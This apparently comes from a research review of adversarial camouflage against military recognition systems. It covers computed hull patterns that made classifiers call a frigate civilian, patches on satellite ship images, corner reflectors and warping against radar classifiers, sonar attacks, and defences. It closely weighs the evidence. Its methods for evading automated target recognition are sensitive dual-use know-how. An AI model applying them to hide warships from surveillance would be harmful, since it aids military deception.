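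These controls are among the best parts of the study, because simply covering part of an object can considerably affect whether it is recognized. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) put patches on aircraft in five photographs. A plain white patch lowered a detector's average precision for aircraft from almost 100% to about 69%. Their computed patches lowered it to about 7%, so most of the drop, but not all of it, came from the computed pattern. In FFI's tests, the plain alternatives changed no labels.

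The computed patterns made the classifiers read the frigate as civilian, but pasting on pieces of a cruise ship did not, though people might expect it to. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that models rely partly on image features that predict a label but mean nothing to people. It doesn't prove the argument, since FFI tried only a few pieces of cruise ship and did not search for the most effective ones.

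### Strong against one network, weak against the rest

Aurdal and colleagues found in 2019 that their camouflage was "very effective" against the network they used to create it. In the September 2020 study, the researchers tested how well such camouflage worked against other networks. They trained one generator against the broad 18-layer classifier and another against the narrow one, then tried each pattern on six photographs of frigates, using six classifiers.

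| Classifier that judged the frigates | Pattern made against the broad 18-layer network | Pattern made against the narrow 18-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, 18 layers | Easily fooled (white-box) | No effect |
| Broad, 34 layers | No significant difference from the narrow 34-layer network | No effect |
| Broad, 50 layers | Less confident about one image | No effect |
| Narrow, 18 layers | Fooled by one image of six | Fooled by five images of six (white-box) |
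| Narrow, 34 layers | No significant difference from the broad 34-layer network | Fooled by one image of six |
| Narrow, 50 layers | Affected more than the broad 50-layer network | Apparently less reliable |

Each pattern worked well against the network whose weights the generator could use, but transferred weakly and unevenly to other networks. When the two 18-layer networks were compared, the pattern made against the broad one fooled the narrow one on a single image, and the pattern made against the narrow one had no effect on the broad one.

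Løkken and colleagues think the training data explain this difference. The broad collection includes the frigates and cruise ships from the narrow one, so a generator trained against the broad classifier is exposed to a network that has learned about both types. Training against the narrow classifier does not expose a generator to what a network learns from corvettes, tankers and all the other ships. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers call these results somewhat inconclusive.

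In the one successful transfer between the 18-layer networks, the two networks had the same architecture and overlapping training photographs. FFI defines a grey-box attack as one in which the attacker knows either the architecture or the training data, but not both. By that definition this was a grey-box success, although the researchers reported it with their black-box tests. An attacker who knew nothing about an enemy's classifier would probably do worse.

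The narrow 50-layer network behaved differently from the others. Both patterns seemed to disturb it, including the one made against a broad network, which the researchers had not expected. The network may have been fragile, although it had passed the controls and so was not confused by every altered frigate. Two unexpected results from the same network are weak evidence that the patterns transfer well. FFI said it needed more tests to find the reason.

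This unevenness is mildly good news for the owner of a recognition system. A pattern that fools one model may not fool another, and a disagreement between the two would give an analyst a reason to look at the image. FFI's next experiment shows how an attacker who knows both models might respond.

### Making a classifier less sure

The third pattern came from a generator trained against all four narrow classifiers at once. FFI aimed to make the classifiers less confident that the frigates were military, and did not require the generator to fool all of them completely. Users want a classifier to be very confident before they let a ship pass or raise an alarm, so a pattern can do damage just by lowering that confidence.

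The pattern affected all four networks. Each labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian, but still labelled at least one military. Several of the military labels were uncertain.

FFI set the ambitious target of lowering the probability of "military" to below 25%. With only two possible answers, that meant a probability of more than 75% for "civilian". If the generator had reached this target for every photograph, every frigate would have been labelled civilian.

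Even a smaller loss of confidence takes a strong pattern. For a classifier with two answers, the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities becomes

P(military) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is the amount by which the raw score for "military" exceeds the raw score for "civilian". When the classifier is 97% sure that a ship is military, g is about 3.5. To bring the probability down to 60%, a pattern has to reduce g by about 3.1. To bring it down to 50%, where the label is about to change, the pattern has to reduce g by 3.5. An attacker who can make a confident classifier hesitate has therefore done almost nine-tenths of the work of making it wrong.

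How much that hesitation helps the attacker depends on how the operator has set up the system. If the alarm threshold is 80%, a frigate scored at 60% raises no alarm. If the software instead sends every ship scored between 20% and 80% to a human analyst, the same pattern would bring the frigate to the analyst's attention, and the analyst would probably recognise a warship with strange paint on its side. The attacker might still gain a few minutes if the analyst had many other pictures to check.

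FFI concluded that training a generator on several classifiers makes it possible to weaken a wider range of them. The evidence supports this only for classifiers the attacker already has, because the researchers tested the third pattern on the same four networks used to train the generator, which made all four tests white-box. They also had three broad classifiers suited to testing transfer, but report no results for this pattern on them. The stated ultimate goal was a generator that could fool unknown classifiers, and this experiment did not measure progress towards it.

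The experiment shows that comparing the answers of several models protects a navy less if the attacker has copies of all the models, because one pattern can disturb them all. Even then, the four networks did not fail completely, and an analyst could still have noticed that the system was unusually unsure about ships in clear photographs.

### Noise, low contrast and distance

Paint at sea fades and gets dirty, and cameras do not record it perfectly. In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (April 2020), Løkken, Brattli and colleagues degraded the patterns in various ways and gave the resulting images to the classifier. The more they degraded a pattern, the harder it became to fool the classifier. Their September paper adds that the patterns withstood noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution.

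A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a pattern covers 10,000 pixels and each pixel adds 0.0005 to the score for "civilian". Together they add 5, which is enough to overturn a very confident answer. If we add random noise as strong as the pattern, some pixels raise the score and others lower it, so the noise mostly cancels out and changes the total by only about 0.05. Halving the contrast is much more damaging, because it halves every pixel's contribution and the total falls to 2.5. Low resolution can do even more harm, because a camera that merges neighbouring light and dark pixels records only grey. Real networks don't add up pixels this simply, but the calculation shows how a pattern can withstand noise and still be lost at low resolution.

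Distance and haze reduce the two qualities that the patterns depend on. A pattern may therefore be least effective at long range, where early warning would be most useful to the defender, and most effective at close range, where a human lookout has a good chance of recognising the frigate.

The effect of real haze is hard to predict from this study. FFI describes degrading the patterns, not the whole photograph. If the rest of the ship remained sharp, the test resembles worn paint more than bad weather. Real haze would degrade the pattern, but it would also hide the guns and masts that the classifier uses to recognize a frigate, so the pattern would have less evidence to overcome. Tests on whole images at different distances would be needed to show which effect is stronger.

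The researchers also trained new generators to make patterns that still work after software degrades them. Their first results indicated that this can make patterns more durable. The improvement is plausible, since training only on perfect images does not penalize details that a slight blur would destroy. The improvement also means that the weaknesses in the first patterns are not fixed limits of such camouflage.

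### How much six photographs can show

FFI's main results come from six photographs of frigates, which are enough to show that the attack can work but too few to estimate how often it would. Five successes in six tries give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true success rate.

The comparisons between networks are shakier still. Suppose a pattern fools a certain classifier on one frigate photograph in six. In a test of six photographs, it would fail on all of them about a third of the time:

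(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33

The difference between one success and none could therefore easily be luck. There is stronger evidence that the pattern made against the narrow network failed, because it didn't even lower the confidence of the three broad networks. But those eighteen results come from the same six pictures, so they are not independent.

The generators may also have been trained on the test images. Løkken and colleagues show six frigates as examples of their hand-marked photographs, and credit them to the same six photographers, in the same order, as the test images. They do not state that they kept the test images out of the training set. If the six pictures were among the 500, the white-box results show how well a pattern works on photographs used to create it, and new photographs might give lower figures.

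All the patterns were digital. The researchers softened their edges to imitate paint, but did not paint any on a ship or photograph a ship carrying one. Software can place a pattern in exactly the position used in training, but on a real hull the pattern would bend with the steel, and a camera would see it from changing angles. van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), who studied a white-box attack on a detector of military and civilian land vehicles, warn that such attacks can be sensitive to an object's type, orientation, position and scale. For a ship under way, at least the last three change from one minute to the next.

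The patterns were also designed for greyscale images, so they don't specify colour, which a classifier could use as additional evidence. A navy would have to choose the paints, and their colours could help or spoil the effect. FFI tested only visible light, so the studies don't show how the patterns would affect recognition in infrared images.

Using only two labels may also have helped the attacker. Anything that makes a ship look less military to a two-label classifier also makes it look more civilian. A classifier with several ship types could respond to the same pattern by labelling the frigate a destroyer, which is still a military label. A detector could report an unknown object or miss the ship entirely. FFI's results therefore cannot show whether a pattern adds evidence of a civilian ship or only removes evidence of a frigate.

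The studies show that a classifier can be almost perfect on ordinary photographs of frigates and still fail on altered ones that a person would recognise. This result does not establish that a navy could paint a frigate today and expect an unknown enemy system to classify it as a cargo ship.

### What later researchers did with the idea

FFI's two later papers and papers by other groups cite the 2019 paper, but nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with more frigates and new classifiers. SPIE, the society that published it, lists only two citing publications, so its count must be incomplete.

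Wise and Plested cite it as early work on disguising military equipment, but they studied aircraft and a different problem, how visible the pattern is to people. Their patches hid aircraft from a detector about as well as an existing type of patch, while differing about a third less in colour from the surface underneath. They made each patch for a single photograph, so their results do not show that one subtle pattern would work on a ship from every side.

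*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper by Walter, Barrett and Tam on defending autonomous ships, describes the FFI work in one line as patches that camouflage ships from detection models. This is slightly imprecise, because FFI attacked classifiers and never tested whether a detector would find the frigate. Walter and colleagues also note that few academic papers cover the security of maritime AI, which may help explain why a small experiment from 2019 is still a reference point.

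Two related studies do not cite FFI's work in Norway. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) attacks detectors of ships in overhead images. Reifschneider tested hull patches, which never made a detector mistake a hostile boat for a harmless one in 420 attempts. His boats, detectors and patch sizes differ from FFI's, so his result doesn't refute FFI's, but it is a reason not to assume that FFI's success carries over to other systems.

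Defence institutes have pursued similar ideas on land and in the air. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) found that a patch covering a small part of an object could keep a detector from finding it in aerial images, and concluded that such patches are a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. Wise and Plested objected that the patches were easy to see and so large that they extended beyond the aircraft, where nobody could attach them. FFI's marked areas avoid the second problem because they lie on the ship.

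*The promises and perils of adversarial camouflage*, a post from IQT, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, points out that patches which fool detectors in overhead images are themselves easy to detect, and questions whether they should be called camouflage. This objection is strong when a person looks at the image or software searches it for unusual patterns. It is weaker for a weapon that recognises ships by itself, the situation that worried Aurdal and colleagues in 2019, because there may be nobody to notice the paint.

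*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tries to make the patterns more practical. It argues that many existing patterns are conspicuous and rely on colours that are difficult to make with real pigments. Its method starts from a fixed set of colours and produces patterns closer to ordinary military camouflage. The tests covered the detection of people and give no success rate for ships, but the method addresses the problem of colour, which FFI's greyscale images had left open.

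Belgium is also funding research in this area through the Royal Military Academy's *AI – Resistant Camouflage* project, which runs from 2023 to 2027 with a budget of €0.4 million. Its researchers plan to extend their work from visible light to thermal imaging. In 2025 they published a paper on the threat that realistic patches pose to vision transformers, a newer family of image-recognition models than the ResNets that FFI attacked.

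## Attacks on satellite, radar and sonar recognition, and training models to withstand them

FFI made its patterns for photographs of a ship's side. An optical satellite photographs the deck, SAR records radar echoes and sonar picks up sound, so an attacker must alter something different for each sensor. Researchers have fooled models for all three, mostly by altering recorded data on a computer, and have begun to build models that resist such changes. The most impressive defensive result so far was on images of ground vehicles, against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

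### A ship seen from above

A deck 120 metres long and 15 metres wide would fill 7,200 pixels in a satellite photograph with half-metre pixels, enough to show a patch in some detail. With ten-metre pixels it would fill 18, and any pattern finer than a pixel would blur into a plain shade. Coarse images therefore offer some protection against patches, but they also show little of what distinguishes a frigate from a cargo ship.

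Liu and colleagues tested patches on HRSC2016, a public collection of 1,061 sharp overhead images with 2,976 ships in ports and on open water. They trained the medium, small and nano versions of the YOLOv5 detector and computed patches to hide ships from each one. They then pasted the patches digitally onto the ships in the images. They left out the smallest ships, which had too little room for a patch, so the test covered only ships that appear fairly clearly in satellite images.

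When the attacker knew the detector's weights, the patches succeeded against 49% to 58% of ships. Patches of random noise succeeded against only 7% to 11%, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern rather than from covering part of the deck. The exact drop in performance is less certain because the paper reports the detectors' average precision before the attack as 95% to 97% in its text but 99% in its table.

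A satellite analyst would still see about half the ships. Suppose a patch hides a ship in 54% of images, and an analyst gets four images of its berth in a month. If each image were an independent chance, the ship would escape notice in all four about 8.5% of the time:

0.54⁴ ≈ 0.085

The true figure is probably higher, because the same deck and patch appear in every image. Even so, a patch that works well on single images may not hide a ship from someone who takes repeated images of it.

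Researchers commonly vary their training pictures at random, for example by darkening or blurring them, so that the finished patch works in more conditions. But blurring a whole harbour may make the detector mistake part of a pier for a ship, and that error feeds into the score that guides the patch's design, although the patch did not cause it. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues introduced a new method that varies only the ships and leaves the background unchanged.

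This technique, called localized augmentation, raised white-box success against the medium detector from 42.0% to 54.1% but made almost no difference to the other two. The researchers suggest that smaller models extract too little detail for such fine adjustments to matter. The table shows how often the resulting patches succeeded against each detector.

| Patch made for | Medium detector | Small detector | Nano detector |
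|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 54.1% (white-box) | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Small | 34.5% | 49.3% (white-box) | 49.5% |
| Nano | 31.3% | 41.9% | 58.0% (white-box) |

These patches transferred much better than FFI's, but the test was easier because all three detectors tested belong to one family and learned from the same images. Liu and colleagues call the transfer tests black-box, but Reifschneider would call them grey-box.

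Localized augmentation also added little to transfer overall. Across the six transfers, average success rose from 36.8% with no augmentation to 40.9%, and most of the gain came from patches made for the medium detector and tested on the nano one. That pair's gain is 15.6 percentage points in the paper's table but 5.4 in its text. Without this pair, the average gain is less than two points.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that patches work less well on ships than on objects in everyday photographs. A ship is large, and a patch covers too little of it to hide its main features.

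### Changing a radar echo

Paint that deceives a camera has no useful effect on radar echoes, so an attacker has to change how the ship reflects radar to fool a SAR model.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, argue that synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a tempting target because people find its images hard to interpret. Users therefore probably rely on software, and attackers have less need to make their changes look natural.

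Most proposals for physical attacks use corner reflectors, plates joined at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source and so appear as a bright spot. Lemeire and colleagues simulated the effect of reflectors on images from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of ground vehicle, most of them armoured. The researchers searched for arrangements that work from any direction, whereas earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will view the target.

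Four simulated reflectors made a classifier mislabel 69.1% of the images it had previously labelled correctly, averaged over the vehicle types. Four reflectors in random positions caused errors only 7.4% of the time, so a few stray bright spots would rarely cause a mistake. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, but using more reflectors takes more effort and makes them harder to hide.

When the simulated attacker knew the exact viewing direction, the rate reached 99.2%. The researchers measured this on the same images for which they had computed the arrangement, so it is weak evidence about new images. They also warn that attacks in this field can reach very high rates by sacrificing realism.

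The attack transferred unevenly between networks. Arrangements made for the first classifier fooled AlexNet, an older general-purpose network, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled the classifier they were made for. Arrangements made for other networks worked less well on networks they were not made for, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool throughout.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition outside a simulation. Their own simulation ignores both the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors and the parts of the vehicle that would block a reflector from view. They add that an arrangement of reflectors becomes less effective if the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings.

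In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warped MSTAR images, shifting the background more than the vehicle. Against eight models whose weights the attacker knew, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 70.6% to 85.9%. The best of eight other attacks averaged 74.1%.

Radar images contain little detail, and Zhang and colleagues bend the background because, they argue, models compensate by relying heavily on the ground around a vehicle. This is useful for defenders to know. MSTAR may encourage this reliance. Lemeire and colleagues note that all its images of one vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so a classifier might do well partly by recognising the field where a tank stood.

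It is unclear how anyone would warp a real radar image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deceptive jamming, which feeds false echoes to a radar, may work, but they have not tried it.

Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a patch that can make a detector report an object with much less confidence, miss it completely, or report many objects that are not there. False reports could help an attacker at sea even if the real ship stays visible, because analysts would have to check each one.

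### From tanks to ships

MSTAR dominates this research partly because it shows each vehicle from all sides, which public collections of ship images do not. Lemeire and colleagues needed this coverage and could not find it in other SAR collections, including OpenSARShip. Awais and colleagues describe OpenSARShip as having 16 classes, including cargo, tanker, fishing and tug. The other main ship collection, FUSAR-Ship, has 15 main categories from more than 126 satellite scenes. In both, some classes have far more images than others.

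The vehicle tests are good evidence that SAR classifiers have the same basic weakness as photograph classifiers. The sensor works the same way over land and sea, and researchers use many of the same networks for both, but the attacks' success rates on vehicles are a poor guide to their success rates on ships.

One reason is scale. MSTAR images show details down to about 30 centimetres, so a seven-metre tank is about 23 times as long as the smallest visible detail. Sentinel-1's resolution is about 20 metres, so for a 120-metre ship the ratio is only about six. A large steel ship also returns much stronger echoes than a tank. Lemeire and colleagues set the brightness of their reflectors in proportion to the vehicles, so the same reflectors would stand out less on a frigate.

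The simulated attacker could put reflectors on the ground beside the vehicle, but a ship has only water beside it, and it moves and rolls while the radar is recording. Open sea gives a classifier fewer landmarks than a field does, so distorting the background might have less effect.

In both vehicle studies, any wrong label counts as a success. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels a T-72 tank as a T-62, even though the operator still knows from the label that it is a tank. The equivalent at sea would be a frigate labelled as a destroyer, which would not help a navy that wanted its ship to look civilian.

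Direct evidence about ships in SAR images is more limited. *The Research for the Robustness of SAR Ship Identification CNN* tried several kinds of attack on common ship classifiers and found that small changes easily fooled most of them. This agrees with the vehicle results, so ships are probably not an exception.

### Sonar

Sonar software often turns sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. In *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) altered spectrograms directly, and they describe their work as the first attack on deep learning models that identify underwater sounds. A ResNet scored 83.8% under the weakest version of one attack and 6.9% under the strongest. A newer type of network designed for underwater sound scored 8.1% under the weakest version and 0% under all the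 stronger ones. The classes included ferries, tankers, tugs and fishing boats, but no warships. An attacker at sea could not edit the listener's spectrogram and would have to make the ship itself sound different, and the water would distort the added sound before it reached the listener. Feng and colleagues also found that some ways of preparing the sound for the model may make the model harder to fool.

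### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is a defence in which software attacks a model while the model is still learning and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. With w for the model's weights, the task is

find the w that makes the average of [max L(f_w(x + d), y)] over the training images as small as possible, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The search inside the brackets looks for the change d to an image, within the limit ε, that increases the loss the most. The outer search adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even after this change. Researchers call this a min-max problem.

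Suppose a classifier gives the correct label "frigate" a probability of 0.95 on the original image and 0.10 after the worst permitted change. A common loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is about 0.05 for the original image and 2.3 for the altered one. Adversarial training uses the altered image, so it keeps adjusting the weights when ordinary training, which uses only the original, has almost nothing left to correct.

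Because software cannot check every permitted change to an image, it usually approximates the worst one with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in many small steps, each of which raises the loss, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The model learns to withstand changes of the kind and size used in training, but it may remain weak against others.

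Zhang and colleagues found that that gap can be large. Against a ResNet without a defence, PGD succeeded 79.1% of the time and their bending attack 81.7%. Adversarial training cut PGD's success rate to 48.3% but the bending attack's only to 63.0%, probably because the training covered changes in the brightness of pixels, while bending moves them. They do not state whether they recomputed the attacks against the defended model, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

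Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give figures for ships as well as vehicles. They mainly aimed to fit adversarially trained models onto small, efficient chips that a satellite could carry. They trained three classifiers on MSTAR and on five ship classes from FUSAR-Ship, then attacked them with PGD, which could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the full brightness range. The table gives the accuracy of the full-size models.

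| Adversarially trained classifier | Vehicles, unaltered | Vehicles, attacked | Ships, unaltered | Ships, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

The ship classifiers lose 6 to 12 percentage points of accuracy under attack, less than the same designs lose on vehicles. This smaller loss does not show that they are robust, because they label only about half of the unaltered ships correctly. A classifier that gave every ship the same label would lose no accuracy under attack.

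Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the ship data, including the severe imbalance between classes. They also had only 500 ship images for training, compared with 2,747 vehicle images. They compared only adversarially trained models, so their results do not show how much of the low accuracy comes from the data and how much from the defence.

The attacker in these tests knew the weights of the defended model, which makes the tests stricter than most in this field. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so there is no separate defence to keep secret. However, the researchers tested with the same type of attack they had used in training, but with more steps. An attacker could choose a different type, such as bending.

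Shrinking the models reduced this protection only slightly. One AlexNet for vehicles became 18 times smaller and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy under attack. The version for ships became almost 13 times smaller with practically no loss. A satellite's limited computing power is therefore a weak reason to forgo adversarial training.

In *RAFS-Net*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to a ship surveillance model. On a set of attacked ship images, they claim a 9.1% gain in mean average precision (the average precision for each class, averaged over all classes). The abstract gives no starting score. If the model started at 50%, a gain of 9.1 percentage points would bring it to 59.1%, but a relative gain of 9.1% would bring it only to 54.6%.

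The abstract also does not state whether the attacker knew about the defence. Some gain is plausible, since adversarial training usually helps against attacks like those used in training. But the 9.1% could overstate the protection without a test in which the attacker adapts to the finished model.

Detectors are harder to train to withstand attacks because they must label an object, place a box around it and estimate their own confidence, and training that protects one of these tasks can weaken another. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* proposes attacking all three tasks during training and balancing the protection across classes. It reports substantial gains under PGD attacks on DIOR, a collection of overhead images, with the detector staying accurate on unaltered images. The balance between classes would matter for warships because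 they are rare, so a detector's average score could rise even as its protection of the warship class got worse.

### Voting over simulated radar views

Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and alter what it receives. In randomized smoothing, software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one and takes the label that the classifier gives most often:

h(x) = the most common value of f(x + z), where z is random noise

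An attack computed for one exact image may fail once noise is added. The method can also come with a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size will not alter the answer.

Radar image classifiers tolerate noise poorly, which limits randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MSTAR images. With faint noise, accuracy was 99.5% on unattacked images but 0% under the strongest PGD attack. Noise ten times as strong raised accuracy under that attack to about 21% but cut accuracy on unattacked images to 20%. Zhang and colleagues also found that randomized smoothing helped little, reducing the success rate of PGD by only about two percentage points.

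Brignac and colleagues used new viewpoints instead of noise. Their generative model takes one radar image of a vehicle and produces images of how it might look from other radar positions. The classifier labels each image, and the majority label becomes the final answer. The correct label is the same from every viewpoint, but an adversarial change computed for one view probably won't carry over to the others.

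| Attack on the vehicle images | No defence | 1 view | 5 views | 10 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 85.1% | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 0.0% | 82.4% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| OTSA with three added bright points | 30.5% | 75.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |

Voting across five redrawn views of the image raised accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from 0% to 91.8%. A single view raised it to 82.4%, so most of the protection came from the redrawing. The generator has learned what vehicles look like on radar and apparently does not reproduce most of the attacker's changes.

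The defence did less well against OTSA, which adds simulated bright points to the vehicle instead of altering pixels freely. Real reflectors would also add bright points, so the 85.6% in the OTSA row is probably a better guide to a physical attack than the 94.2% above it. Brignac and colleagues also tested a similar attack, SMGAA, which they describe as matching changes someone could make to a real scene. Lemeire and colleagues disagree because SMGAA may place bright points in a radar shadow, which cannot return an echo.

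The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier, so the 91.8% applies only to an attacker who is unaware of the generator defence. An attacker who knew about it could search for a change that survives in most of the generated views. Brignac and colleagues leave testing such an attack to future work.

The test set was also small, at a reported 500 images, although some of the paper's percentages, such as 99.45%, cannot come from a single pass over exactly 500. With about that many images, a difference of two percentage points could be due to chance. The defence also needs more computing than randomized smoothing, because the generator has to produce each image before the classifier can label it.

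Using this defence for ships would require radar images of the same ship from many known directions, which the public ship collections lack. It could also introduce errors even without an attack. A generator trained only on merchant ships might redraw a frigate as a freighter, and every view would then support the wrong label.

### Detecting or removing the change

A system could also check whether someone has altered an image and pass suspicious ones to a person. *A Robust Defense Mechanism Against Adversarial Attacks in Maritime Autonomous Ship* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) proposes a defence that could support such a check. The defence learns a statistical description of maritime images from a Singapore collection and adjusts its decision boundaries over time. An image that fits the description poorly would be suspect.

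Unaltered images can look unusual too. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of them, the operator in the invented example, with 1,000 contacts in a week, would get about ten false alerts. Rare types of ship, including warships, would probably cause more than their share. Attackers can also prepare for such checks. Lemeire and colleagues describe digital attacks on SAR that keep the altered image physically plausible so that it is harder to detect.

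Disagreement between the labels for the generated views might provide another warning. If the system classified six views of a ship as "cargo ship" and four as "frigate", it could flag the result as uncertain and send the image to an analyst. Brignac and colleagues used only the majority label and did not test this.

Compressing an image discards fine detail, which may remove an attacker's change without anyone having to detect it. When Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, it cut the success rate of PGD from 79.1% to 46.2%, slightly more than adversarial training did, but the bending attack still succeeded 78.6% of the time. These results support Walter and colleagues, who argue against relying on a single defence such as compression or adversarial training and propose combining several sensors.

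### Whether the models could still tell warships from merchant ships

None of these studies reports how often an attack made a military ship look civilian, or how often a defence prevented it. Liu and colleagues trained their detectors on a single class, "ship", so a patch could hide a vessel but not make it look like another type. Wickramasinghe and colleagues give one accuracy figure for all five ship classes. If some of those classes were military, a warship labelled "cargo" would count the same in that figure as a merchant ship mistaken for another kind of merchant ship.

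The vehicle studies could come closer to answering the question without new experiments. MSTAR includes a truck and a bulldozer as well as tanks, so a table of the wrong labels each attack produced would show how often a tank was misclassified as a truck. A similar table for ships would need radar images of warships with reliable labels. Ship images are usually labeled by matching them to AIS broadcasts, but this often cannot provide reliable labels for warships.

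## Whether adversarial patches work on a hull at sea

Reifschneider studied small boats seen from the shore and, unlike the satellite and radar studies, counted separately the cases where a boat was wrongly labelled harmless. His hull patches never caused that error in 420 attempts, though attempts to hide a boat from the camera's detector succeeded up to 29% of the time. He added the patches to the pictures with software, so his figures leave out much of what would happen to paint on a real hull.

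### What paint has to survive

Distance removes a pattern's detail. The width of a patch in a camera image is roughly

pixels across the patch = (patch width × image width in pixels) / (2 × distance × tan(half the camera's field of view))

A hypothetical shore camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 5 degrees would show a two-metre patch about 44 pixels wide at one kilometre. At five kilometres the patch would be only about 9 pixels wide, too few for fine detail.

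Reifschneider attacked only boats whose bounding box measured at least 32 pixels on its shorter side. The hypothetical camera would show a boat standing two metres above the water at that size from about 1.4 kilometres, which the boat would cover in roughly a minute at 40 knots. A stronger lens would extend that distance, but the tests provide little evidence about longer ranges.

A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide. Glare reduces contrast, and spray briefly covers parts of the hull.

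Pigments cannot match every computed colour, and the same paint looks different at noon and at dusk. Reifschneider therefore kept his patches smooth and close to a set of printable colours. This makes his test more realistic than one with unlimited colours, and probably weakens the attack.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

A pattern tuned to one clear picture may fail as soon as the boat turns. The usual remedy is called expectation over transformation. "Expectation" is the statistical term for an average, and a "transformation" here is a change in how the object appears to the camera. Software simulates many viewing conditions and searches for the pattern that works best on average across them:

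find the p that makes the average of C(t(x')) over many viewing conditions t as small as possible

Here x' is the picture with the pattern p on the boat, and C is the detector's confidence that it has found the boat. The transformation t changes the view, for example by adding blur or glare. FFI's generators averaged over photographs of different frigates, while this method also averages over conditions that nobody has photographed.

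Suppose a detector reports a boat when its confidence is at least 0.5. One pattern cuts the confidence to 0.1 in a clear view but leaves it at 0.9 in glare and in spray, for an average of 0.63. Another cuts it to 0.4 in all three conditions, which hides the boat each time. The method selects the second pattern because its average is lower, although the first lowers the confidence much further in a clear view.

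This helps only if the simulation resembles the sea. Reifschneider simulated changes of scale, rotation, motion blur, glare, spray, a low camera angle and a rough sea. He used the same software to compute and test the patches, so the test contained exactly the kinds of glare and spray that the patches were prepared for. Real glare may differ, and the patches would then probably do worse.

### Three detectors and a few dozen boats

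Reifschneider trained three detectors on his collection of ship pictures. He computed the patches on two of them, a small and a large version of YOLO. The third was a transformer, a different type of network, which he used only to test the patches. He counted only pictures in which the detector had found the hostile boat before the attack, which left 33 to 37 pictures per detector.

| What the attacker knew | Boats hidden | Boats relabelled as harmless |
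|---|---|---|
| Everything about the small YOLO (white-box) | 18% (6 of 33) | None |
| Everything about the large YOLO (white-box) | 23% (8 of 35) | None |
| The other size of YOLO (grey-box) | 18–29% | None |
| Only a YOLO, while the target was the transformer (black-box) | 5–8% | None |

The percentages are rough because there are so few pictures. Six successes in 33 give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%, and eight in 35 give about 12% to 39%, so the test cannot show which YOLO model is easier to fool. The black-box figures depend on two or three boats. Reifschneider himself warns against drawing conclusions from single-digit differences.

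Bad viewing conditions can hide a boat without any patch, so counting every hidden boat can overstate the patch's effect. Suppose spray alone hides 10 of 35 boats, and spray and a patch together hide 15. Counting all 15 gives the attack a success rate of 43%. Reifschneider excluded the boats that the conditions had already hidden, which in this example gives 5 of 25, or 20%.

Even after this correction, severe glare and spray raised the share of hidden boats by up to 22 percentage points, but a rough sea made little difference. The black-box rate peaked at 16.7%, still below every white-box and grey-box rate in ordinary conditions.

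FFI's tests on degraded patterns did not settle whether bad weather would help the attacker, by obscuring the ship, or the defender, by obscuring the pattern. In Reifschneider's simulation, glare and spray helped the attacker, probably because when a detector's confidence in a boat is already low, a small further reduction is enough to make it miss the boat.

The attempts to relabel a hostile boat as "fishing" or "recreational" failed. The detectors usually still reported a hostile boat, and when that report disappeared, neither label replaced it, so the attack had at most hidden the boat. This is the most important result for a defender, because a presence check would catch a hidden boat but not a relabelled one.

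If the 420 relabelling attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. But the same few dozen boats appear repeatedly. If the evidence is worth only 35 independent boats, the true rate could be as high as 8%. Reifschneider does not claim that relabelling at sea is impossible. He had only 261 pictures of hostile craft, and he tested one method of making patches, one transfer between sizes of YOLO and one other architecture. His detectors are open-source stand-ins for commercial systems whose designs are not public.

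The tests also used single pictures. A boat that approaches for several minutes appears in thousands of video frames, and the experiment does not show whether a patch that hides it in one frame would keep it hidden.

### Why FFI's patterns changed labels and these did not

Nobody has tested what caused the difference, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

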